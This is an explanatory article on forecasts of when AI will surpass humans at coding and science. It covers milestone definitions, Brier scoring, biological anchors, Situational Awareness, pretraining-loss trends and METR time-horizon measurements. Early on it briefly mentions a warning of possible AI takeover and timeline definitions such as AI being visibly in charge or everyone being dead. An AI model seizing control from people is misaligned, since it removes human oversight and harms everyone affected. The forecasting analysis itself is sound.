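# Forecasts that AI will surpass humans at coding and science within a decade, and how they have fared

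## What is being forecast and how a forecast is judged

Since about 2020, a growing number of researchers, company leaders and professional forecasters have predicted that artificial intelligence (AI) will outperform the best humans at programming and scientific research within three to ten years. In late 2026 they still disagreed widely about the date. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reported two of their estimates in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, put the chance that AI would be more competent than any human expert before 2029 at above 50%. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, put the same chance at around 20% and gave 2040 as a median date for full automation.

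Forecasts like these are hard to compare because they often give dates for different events. For example, in November 2026 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned of a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months, while Patel explained in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) why superintelligence was likely by 2030. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz separates six things "timelines" can mean: the time until a system has some stated ability, until AI changes the physical world, until human decisions can no longer alter the outcome, until AI has taken over AI research, until AI is visibly in charge, and until everyone is dead.

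### The milestones

The definition of high-level machine intelligence in the table below comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024). The other definitions follow the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a mathematical model of AI progress, and the group's later updates to it.

| Milestone | Reached when | What it does not require |
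|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI | AI's effect on the world is at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution | Any particular ability |
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | That anyone actually uses the machines |
| Automated coder (AC) | A leading AI company would sooner lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Judgment about which research to do |
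| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | A company would sooner rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI | Skill outside AI research |
| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks | Physical work |
| Superintelligence | AI is much better than the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks | Physical work |

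The tests behind the last three rows are thought experiments. An SAR must qualify as an AC and also match the top human researcher in "research taste", the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from their results. Under the AI Futures Project's definition, a TED-AI could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. A superintelligence must lead the best humans by twice as much as they lead the median professional. Companies are unlikely to run these experiments, so people will be able to dispute for some time whether a system has passed. HLMI has a similar weakness, because survey respondents were told to think of "feasibility, not adoption".

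Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the best-known term and the most loosely defined. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines it as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, which it divides into ten abilities weighted at 10% each. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, judges a system by whether it has all the cognitive capabilities that humans have. The AI Futures Project has mostly stopped using the term, except as a vague name for the whole group of milestones.

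The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *broad timelines*, still finds the term AGI useful. He compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain, which hikers can plan for from the valley, though once the haze begins they cannot agree on whether they are inside it. Ord notes that by February 2026 an article in *Nature* was arguing that the best existing systems already counted as AGI. People who accept that argument will give very different dates for AGI from people who require more of it, even if they expect the same things to happen next.

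The choice of milestone can change a forecast by decades. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers (HLMI), and others when machines could take over every occupation. The pooled answers gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation of occupations by 2116. The 69-year gap is strange, since HLMI could presumably do every job. The researchers do not know what explains it. They suggest that respondents may have considered physical work when asked about occupations but not when asked about HLMI, or that thinking about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, made full automation seem further off.

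Individual forecasters' dates can also differ because they refer to different events. Eli Lifland, a colleague of Kokotajlo, gave a median date of mid-2030 for an AC in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Erdil's date for full automation is ten years later. Both could be right, because companies might stop needing human programmers a decade before AI automates the rest of the economy.

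### Medians, most likely years and conditions

A careful forecaster spreads probability over many years. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is 50% likely to have happened. The mode is the single most likely year. For AI milestones the median usually falls later than the mode, because the event cannot happen in the past but could be delayed almost indefinitely, which gives the distribution a long right tail. Kokotajlo's early 2026 curve for TED-AI, which Ord reproduces, peaked in 2028 but gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. Its median was 2030, and the middle 80% of the probability ran from 2027 to some point after 2050.

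*AI 2027* is the standard example of confusion between a forecaster's most likely year and their median. In this month-by-month scenario, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) placed superhuman AI in 2027 because that was their most likely year, though their medians were later. Alexander suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat it as an "80th percentile fast scenario". Newspapers later compared the old most likely year with newer dates based on medians, which exaggerated how much later the group's forecasts had become, as the AI Futures Project objected in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). Kokotajlo's median had still moved substantially, from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026.

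One remedy is to quote two points on the curve. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends reporting, for example, that experts think full automation is unlikely (20%) by 2048 but probable (80%) by 2103. The answers still depend on how the question is worded. Grace and colleagues found that the 50% point for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 34 years away when they asked for its probability by given years, but 17 years away when they asked for the years that matched given probabilities.

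Many forecasts also carry a condition. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an SAR was likely to arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". The survey's HLMI question likewise assumed that science continues "without major negative disruption". Such a condition keeps politics out of a technical forecast, but it makes the stated probability higher than the one a reader should plan with. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 50% chance if nobody slows AI development and 10% if somebody does, and thinks a slowdown 30% likely. The overall probability is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.38. If a slowdown happens, the 50% forecast can't be judged right or wrong. People may also disagree about whether a three-month pause was "substantial", since forecasters rarely settle that in advance.

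### Ways of scoring

Most people judge a forecast as a hit or a miss: if someone named 2027, they check whether the event has happened by the end of that year. This works for a flat assertion, but it treats a 55% forecast and a 95% forecast alike. It also treats a median as a deadline, although the forecaster gave a 50% chance that the event would not have happened by then. Ord observes that most people take a named year as the point from which they can complain that nothing has happened.

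The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, takes the probability into account. For a yes-or-no event its usual form is

(*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible score, and a person who always answers 50% always gets 0.25. Suppose an event happens to which one forecaster had given 10% and another 60%. The 10% forecast scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 and the 60% forecast scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16, so the more confident forecaster did much better. Had the event not happened, the scores would have been 0.01 and 0.36.

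One event is weak evidence about who forecasts well. If events of a certain kind happen 30% of the time, a forecaster who always says 10% will have an average Brier score of 0.3 × 0.81 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.25, and one who always says 60% will average 0.3 × 0.16 + 0.7 × 0.36 = 0.30. Lower scores are better, so the 10% forecaster is the better of the two, but will still score worse in the 30% of cases where the event happens. Over many events, a forecaster gets the lowest average score by stating the true probability, and exaggerating in either direction makes the average worse.

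By the same arithmetic, the outcome at the end of 2028 will not come close to settling the disagreement between Kokotajlo and Erdil. This calculation assumes that Kokotajlo gives a 50% probability that AI will have surpassed every human expert by then, and that Erdil gives 20%. If it has, Kokotajlo scores 0.25 and Erdil 0.64, and by Bayes' rule a reader who began with equal trust in the two should end up 71% in favour of Kokotajlo's view. If it has not, Kokotajlo scores 0.25 and Erdil 0.04, and the same reader should end up 62% in favour of Erdil's view.

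A detailed scenario can also be judged by the pace of progress, which is the speed of real events as a share of the speed in the scenario. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project put this at roughly 65% for *AI 2027*. At that pace, an event that the scenario places 24 months after its publication in April 2025 would take 24 / 0.65 ≈ 37 months and arrive in May 2028. Using this calculation, the group concluded that an AC would arrive in 2028 if the pace held. By October the figure was 70–90%, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

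An average like this can mislead. A discussion on the blog Second Thoughts pointed out that the 65% average included revenue at 80% of the predicted level and uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up people's work, at only 17%. Test scores and data-centre construction had pulled the average up. Yet uplift matters most for the later part of the scenario, where AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. The assessment then changed quickly. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues judged that the acceleration due to AI was running five months ahead of the scenario.

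### Near dates and distant dates

A forecast made in 2025 that AI would surpass human experts by 2027 can be checked at the end of 2027, but a forecast of 2047 can be proved wrong before 2047 only if AI surpasses them sooner. Until then, each year in which this does not happen seems to support the later date, even though many people with short-timeline forecasts (those that expect AI to surpass the best humans at research or most intellectual work within about ten years) also thought it probably would not happen that year. A list of failed AI predictions will therefore contain mostly near dates, partly because near dates have often been wrong and partly because most of the distant dates have not yet arrived.

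Forecasters deserve some credit for making predictions that could fail early. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that by "sticking our necks out" they made it possible to check years later who was right. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave about a 6% chance to the AI company Anthropic's prediction that "powerful AI" would arrive by early 2027, but praised the company for making a prediction at all. It also supplied the precise wording that Anthropic had left out, so that events could prove the prediction false.

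Forecasters revise their dates, which makes their records harder to judge. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 from December 2022 to January 2025, then moved to December 2030 within a year. Lifland's moved from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025, and then to 2035 by January 2026, according to the AI Futures Project's own history. A forecaster can keep moving a date back without having made an error. If an event has a constant 10% chance of happening each year, the median wait is always 6.6 years, so an honest forecaster will move the date back by one year every year until the event occurs. But a forecaster who is wrong can also keep moving the date back indefinitely, so a fair score has to use the forecast as it was when published.

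Intermediate predictions avoid much of this difficulty. Anyone can check a forecast of next year's test score or a company's revenue within a year, and the result can count against the slow view as easily as the fast one. Todd scored 18 months of these predictions. In August 2025, Todd had predicted that AI would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, by the end of 2026. That was well above what most others expected, and AI reached 53% by the end of 2025. Most forecasters expected that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a human expert three hours, and it did so in April. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined $90 billion of annualised revenue by the end of 2026, which they passed by July. Even *AI 2027* underestimated revenue, forecasting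 $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. The slow view did better on the wider economy. Todd and most other forecasters had expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and none has appeared.

Intermediate predictions are the best evidence available, although they do not measure the milestones themselves. Sceptics dispute that a system with a high score on a programming test is closer to replacing a researcher. The results are also not independent, because faster progress raises test scores, task lengths and revenue together. Five forecasts that all proved too low are therefore weaker evidence than five separate mistakes would be. The most useful intermediate predictions are those on which the two sides disagree. For 2027, Patel reports, Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control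 robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence.

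## Forecasting from computing power

In the oldest quantitative argument for a date, forecasters estimate how much computation human-level intelligence needs and project the year when that much will be affordable. The price of computation has fallen fairly steadily for decades, so they can project it with some confidence. The amount that intelligence needs is much more of a guess, and most forecasters have based their estimates on the human brain.

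### Moravec and Kurzweil

The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power by scaling up from the retina. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he estimated that the retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second, and that a robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina would therefore take about 10⁹ instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina, so he put the whole brain at 10¹⁴ instructions a second, up from 10¹³ in his earlier book *Mind Children* (1988). In *Robot* (1999), he expected machines that reason like humans by about 2040.

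In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the inventor Ray Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection to estimate that the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) adds two dates that he still defends: 2029 for a machine that passes the Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a human in conversation, and 2045 for the "Singularity", when machine intelligence vastly exceeds that of all humans.

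| Forecast | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec (1988): 10¹³ operations a second in a supercomputer | 2010 | Came true early, soon after 2000 |
| Moravec (1988): the same speed for $1,000 | 2030 | Came true early, by about 2017 |
| Moravec (1998): 10¹⁴ in cheap machines | 2020s | Came true, counting the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses |
| Kurzweil (1999): 2 × 10¹⁶ for $1,000 | About 2020 | Missed by a factor of 100 or more |
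| Kurzweil (2005): Turing test | 2029 | Open; Kurzweil means a long test with expert judges |
| Moravec (1999): human-level robots | 2040 | Open |
| Kurzweil (2005): Singularity | 2045 | Open |

Moravec's dates for brain-speed hardware were good, even cautious, but a computer as fast as a brain still needs a program. In modern machine learning, that program comes from training, in which a computer adjusts a network's parameters (its internal numerical settings) over a huge number of examples. Training a model takes vastly more computation than running it for a second. Forecasting when intelligent machines will arrive therefore requires estimating when somebody can afford to train them.

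### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made that change. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated when a company could afford to train a model capable of transformative AI. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation, and the central formula is

training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *KP*^α

*F* is the computation the model performs per second of human-speed thought. Cotra estimated the brain's computation at about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second and raised this tenfold for a model built with 2020 designs. *H* is the effective horizon, roughly how many seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a change in the model's behaviour was an improvement. The last term is the number of these stretches that training requires. This number rises with *P*, the model's parameter count. Cotra's central value for *P* was 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly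 below the number of synapses in a human brain.

The training estimate depends heavily on the horizon, *H*. For example, if *F* is 10¹⁶, *H* is one second and training needs 10¹⁵ stretches of experience, the total is 10³¹ FLOP. If each stretch lasts a year, *H* is about 3 × 10⁷ seconds and the total rises to 3 × 10³⁸ FLOP. Cotra called the horizon the biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from one second to several years was plausible.

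Each of the report's six anchors gives a different estimate of how much training is enough. The table lists Cotra's median for each anchor, assuming 2020 methods, and the weight she gave it.

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What a brain computes while growing up, adjusted well upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | The formula, with lessons lasting seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
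| Genome | The formula, with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The formula, with lessons lasting hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The formula, with lessons lasting weeks to years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Everything that animal brains have computed since neurons evolved | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Cotra assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that every anchor is too low. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train, so the central estimates were eleven or twelve orders of magnitude (factors of ten) higher.

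Cotra then projected three trends to estimate how quickly companies would close that gap. The price of computation would halve every two and a half years. Every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor, better algorithms would halve the computation required, up to a limit. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and double every two years until it hit 1% of US output. The resulting distribution, which Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reviewed, gave a 10% chance that transformative AI would be affordable by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

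Many forecasters now think that median is about twenty years too late, and most of the error came from underestimating algorithmic progress. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra's assumptions implied that effective compute (training computation adjusted for better algorithms) would grow about 3.6-fold a year. It actually grew about 10.7-fold a year, with computation growing 3.6-fold and algorithms adding a 3.0-fold gain. Cotra was nearly right about spending and chip prices but had assumed an algorithmic gain of only about 1.3-fold a year. Effective compute would take 22 years to grow by twelve orders of magnitude at a constant 3.6-fold a year, but only 12 years at 10.7-fold. When John Crox put the measured rates into Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to Cotra's model, the model's date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

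Cotra had warned that algorithmic progress was the least developed part of the model. The estimate of that progress rested mainly on a study of image classifiers, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system fell 44-fold in seven years. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, reasoning that researchers could not optimise directly for a goal nobody had reached. Later research found much faster gains at the frontier than on old, easy tasks.

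The true rate is still uncertain. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computation needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the total is 44-fold in six years, or about 1.9-fold a year, well below the 3.0 in the corrected forecast. But the experiments went only up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and did not include the companies' unpublished methods.

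Critics had attacked the anchors much more than the algorithms. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, argued that the amount of computation the brain does is almost no guide to how much a differently designed machine needs, and that Moravec had made the same mistake in 1988. Yudkowsky also argued for shorter timelines than Cotra's, because if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that Yudkowsky was mostly criticising assumptions the report does not make. Karnofsky valued the method for setting bounds on the date, as he explained in the Cold Takes post *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*.

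Yudkowsky was right about the direction of the error, but the reason is less clear. Astral Codex Ten maintains that no new paradigm has appeared and that existing methods succeeded sooner than Cotra expected. Yudkowsky's defenders reply that models which reason at length before answering, introduced in 2024, changed how AI improves in just the kind of way that a forecast based on training computation would miss. The odder anchors had little effect on the forecast. Nematode worms account for most of the evolution estimate, but keeping only the anchor based on a brain with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result.

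The blogger Nostalgebraist came closest to finding the real fault, complaining that the elaborate model depended on one or two roughly guessed parameters and mentioning algorithmic progress only in passing. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that the model was overconfident because it used single values for such quantities instead of distributions. Wider distributions would have made both early and very late dates more probable.

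Cotra soon moved to earlier dates. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median of about 2040. Cotra had lowered the threshold for what counts as transformative, had come to think training with short horizons was more likely to be enough, and had seen faster progress than expected. Cotra later gave a median of around 2031 for a weaker milestone.

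### Situational Awareness

In the essay series *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner used the last jump in capability to gauge the next one, without reference to the brain. Aschenbrenner estimated that between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, training computation grew by 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude and better algorithms contributed the equivalent of another 1 to 2. Combined, these gains increased effective compute by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude. Over that time, in Aschenbrenner's comparison, models went from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student.

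For 2023 to 2027, Aschenbrenner expected 2 to 3 more orders of magnitude from computation and 1 to 3 from algorithms, a total of 3 to 6. Continuing the trend of half an order a year from each source would give 4 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 4, or a factor of 10,000. His best guess was 5, a factor of 100,000 and about as large as the previous jump. He also expected gains from "unhobbling", changes such as tools, memory and time to think that turn a chatbot into something closer to a remote colleague. He concluded that by 2027 models could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher.

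This leaves the threshold to intuition. Another jump as large as the one from preschooler to high-school student might produce a researcher, but nobody can measure equal steps between school levels. Cotra's numbers allow a rough check. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so five more orders of magnitude would bring effective compute to 2 × 10³⁰, just below the median for the short-horizon anchor. Under Cotra's model, Aschenbrenner's date therefore requires one of the anchors that need less compute to be correct.

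Several people have since graded the essays. Nathan Delisle's audit of June 2025 checked the addition term by term and found the pace roughly right, with individual models up to half an order of magnitude above or below the trend. A scorecard from mid-2026 rated three of eight major predictions as on track: growth in effective compute, trillion-dollar investment (which was ahead of the forecast) and models overtaking college graduates at knowledge work. It marked one wrong. Aschenbrenner had expected openly available models to fade as American companies guarded their methods, but in mid-2026 the best of them were three to six months behind. The scorecard left two predictions open, AI that does a researcher's work by 2027 and a US government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. It judged it too early to grade an intelligence explosion in 2027–2029 or superintelligence in the 2030s.

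In March 2026, Jamie Harris's two-year evaluation estimated AI revenue at no more than $60 billion a year, compared with the $100 billion Aschenbrenner had sketched for mid-2026. This criticism was soon out of date because, as Todd notes, OpenAI and Anthropic had together reached $100 billion by July. However, Aschenbrenner had imagined a single large company earning that much.

The good grade for effective compute also needs qualifying, because GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took only two or three times as much computation to train as GPT-4. Growth of half an order of magnitude a year would have meant more than ten times as much. Models still kept improving, largely through changes that Aschenbrenner had counted separately as "unhobbling."

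### Four drivers instead of one

In March 2025, Benjamin Todd named four sources of AI progress and expected all of them to keep contributing through 2028.

- Pretraining: a base model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of it.
- Reinforcement learning: the model attempts problems with checkable answers, and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones.
- Computation at answer time: the model reasons for longer before it replies.
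- Agent scaffolding: software around the model gives it tools, memory and a way to work through many steps.

A forecast based on four drivers of progress is less likely to fail than a forecast based on one, because progress can continue through the others if one stalls. For example, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o3, a later model trained to reason. The two predicted text about equally well after pretraining, but GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of capability and o3 scored 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

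By October 2026, all four drivers were still working. Of the levels Todd had suggested for the end of 2026, about three were on track and three or four had proved too low. Todd attributes the low forecasts to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last. Many of Todd's numbers fell halfway between the old and new trends, but progress stayed on the new one.

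The argument still lacks a common unit, so nobody can add the gains from reinforcement learning to those from a better scaffold and compare the sum with what a researcher's mind requires. The four drivers therefore support a claim about the direction and speed of progress more than a date. Some of that speed may also have been a one-off. In early 2025 companies typically used 1–10% as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, so they could increase it tenfold very quickly. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of total computation, it can grow only about as fast as the total.

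### What the pretraining data show

Outsiders could only guess how well pretraining was going until November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's own measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki argues that most techniques in modern AI harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of data. He therefore thinks the measure to track is how well the model predicts.

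The measure is pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model sees the first three words, and the tester looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate". Repeating this for every token (a word or piece of a word) in a text and averaging the negative logarithms gives

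loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ

where *pᵢ* is the probability the model gave to the *i*-th token and *N* is the number of tokens. Lower is better. OpenAI used a sample of its own code that the models had not seen in training.

GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, which means the typical (geometric mean) probability it gave to the correct token was 37%, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91 (40%), and a model at about 0.76 (47%) began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68 (about 50%), and thinks AI could conceivably bring a rapid series of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

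Cotra, by then at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, analysed the figures with Denain and Cunningham in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). They fitted two straight lines to the published losses, leaving out OpenAI's internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Going from 0.76 to Pachocki's next window would take about three years at the earlier rate and five or six months at the later one.

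The acceleration is surprising because the usual scaling laws predict that loss will fall more and more slowly if computation grows at a steady percentage rate. Under these laws, loss approaches a floor, so each tenfold increase in computation reduces it by less than the last. A sevenfold acceleration implies that computation grew much faster, that methods became much better, or that the comparison is flawed.

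A less dramatic explanation, which fits the timing well, is that OpenAI was catching up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and began to fall quickly only with GPT-5.3. The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. If so, loss fell unusually slowly before GPT-5.3 and has fallen unusually quickly since, and neither rate is a good guide to 2027. It would also mean that outsiders who saw little progress in OpenAI's base models before 2026 were right, but should not have expected the stall to last.

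The measurement also has problems. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for this. Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI admits that the sample of unseen code is small. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) provides some support with a curve for Anthropic, where Kaplan is chief science officer, that also shows loss falling over time. Kaplan also notes that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning.

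The harder problem for a forecaster, which Cotra also faced with the brain, is predicting what an AI will be able to do. Yudkowsky remarked, in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. Pachocki could connect a loss of 0.76 to new mathematics only after the mathematics had appeared, and no theory connects a loss of 0.69, or any other value, to an AI that outperforms the best scientists.

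### The expected slowdown around 2030

The computation used to train leading models can't keep growing as fast as it has. Since 2010 it has grown about 4.2-fold a year, while individual chips have improved about 1.35-fold a year. If training runs last equally long, the number of chips in the largest run has to roughly triple every year. At that rate, the largest run would go from 100,000 chips to 29 million within five years. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, it would then draw more than 40 gigawatts, almost a tenth of average US electricity consumption.

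Forecasters therefore expect a slowdown around the end of the decade. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) estimated that it would probably start around 2029. By 2028–2030, a model trained at a two-gigawatt site might use 900 times as much computation in pretraining as GPT-4. Another increase of similar size would need new chip factories and perhaps companies that earn $1 trillion a year, and might not come until the mid-2030s.

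Todd and Aschenbrenner both inferred that if AI does not reach human level by about 2030, it may take much longer. As a simplified example, suppose the effective compute needed for human-level AI is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next ten orders of magnitude, and that effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year from 2027 to 2030 and a quarter of an order a year after that. The chance of reaching human level is then 10% in each of the first four years and 2.5% in each later year. The total chance is 40% by the end of 2030 and reaches 50% only at the end of 2034.

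The slowdown adds nothing to the probability of AI before 2030, although people often cite it as a reason to expect AI soon. Without the slowdown, the same calculation still gives 40% by the end of 2030, and the median falls in 2031. The 40% comes from assuming that the threshold is within the next ten orders of magnitude. If it could be anywhere in the next twenty, the probability drops to 20% and the median moves to 2054. The forecast date therefore depends more on where the threshold lies, which Cotra and Yudkowsky disagreed about, than on the exact year in which chip supplies tighten.

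The sharpness of the slowdown will depend on algorithms. Researchers test new methods by training models, so a shortage of chips could slow algorithmic progress too. But a METR researcher quoted by Mowshowitz thinks a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research comes from using computation more efficiently. If AI systems are producing those gains, effective compute could keep growing quickly after growth in the chip supply slows.

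## Extrapolating the length of tasks AI can complete

Forecasters who rely on computing power have to guess how much computation an expert-level AI needs. Since March 2025, many forecasters have avoided that guess by extending a trend in what AI systems can already do. The trend comes from METR, which describes an AI's ability by its time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR measures a task's length by how long a human expert needs to do it. The best models' horizon grew from a few seconds in 2019 to about half a day in early 2026, and forecasters can easily extend the trend to a month or a year of human work. They disagree about how fast the horizon is growing and about what an AI with a one-year horizon could do.

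### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) bases the measure on 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking the shell script out of four file names, take a few seconds. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another takes about an hour, and speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30 takes about eight hours. A computer scores every task.

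The researchers first timed human professionals, who had about five years of relevant experience. They used more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times or, if there are none, usually a researcher's estimate. Next, 13 AI models from 2019 to 2025 attempted the same tasks. For each model, the researchers then fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

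*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln *h* − ln *t*)))

Here *p* is the model's chance of success at a task that takes a human time *t*. The fit chooses the two other numbers, *h* and β, to make the observed successes and failures as likely as possible. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives exactly 50%, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The slope β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for *t* gives the horizon at any other success rate:

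horizon at success rate *p* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β)

The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β), where *h* is the 50% horizon and β is the slope. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, METR (2026) estimated a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, and its figures imply an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. The slope is therefore about 0.6, and the model's predicted chance of completing a one-hour task is 81%.

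The curve is much less reliable at its ends. The same slope would give Opus 4.6 a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds. METR does not report 99% horizons, because measuring one would take about 300 very diverse tasks of each length.

A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a human 12 hours. The AI usually finishes them several times faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the AI's chance of success can vary widely from one task to another. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which then had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

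### From seven months to under four

In 2025, Kwa and colleagues found that the best models' 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models at the time, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. Extending the trend, they expected the horizon to reach one working month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031.

In January 2026, METR (2026) published version 1.1 of the estimates, based on 228 tasks. The number of tasks that take eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had human timings for only five of the 31. The doubling time since 2019 was still 196 days, or between six and seven months, but it was 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

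Some of this acceleration came from the change of tasks. On the old set, the doubling times were 165 days since 2023 and 109 since 2024. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper. Version 1.1 also overlaps heavily with the original. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) counts 155 tasks and 1,707 runs that appear in both, so version 1.1 does not independently confirm the original trend.

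Opus 4.6 was released a few days later, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours (95% interval 5.3 to 66 hours). Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released a year earlier, had a horizon of 60 minutes on the same tasks. If the best horizon had doubled every seven months, it would have reached only about 3.3 hours in that year.

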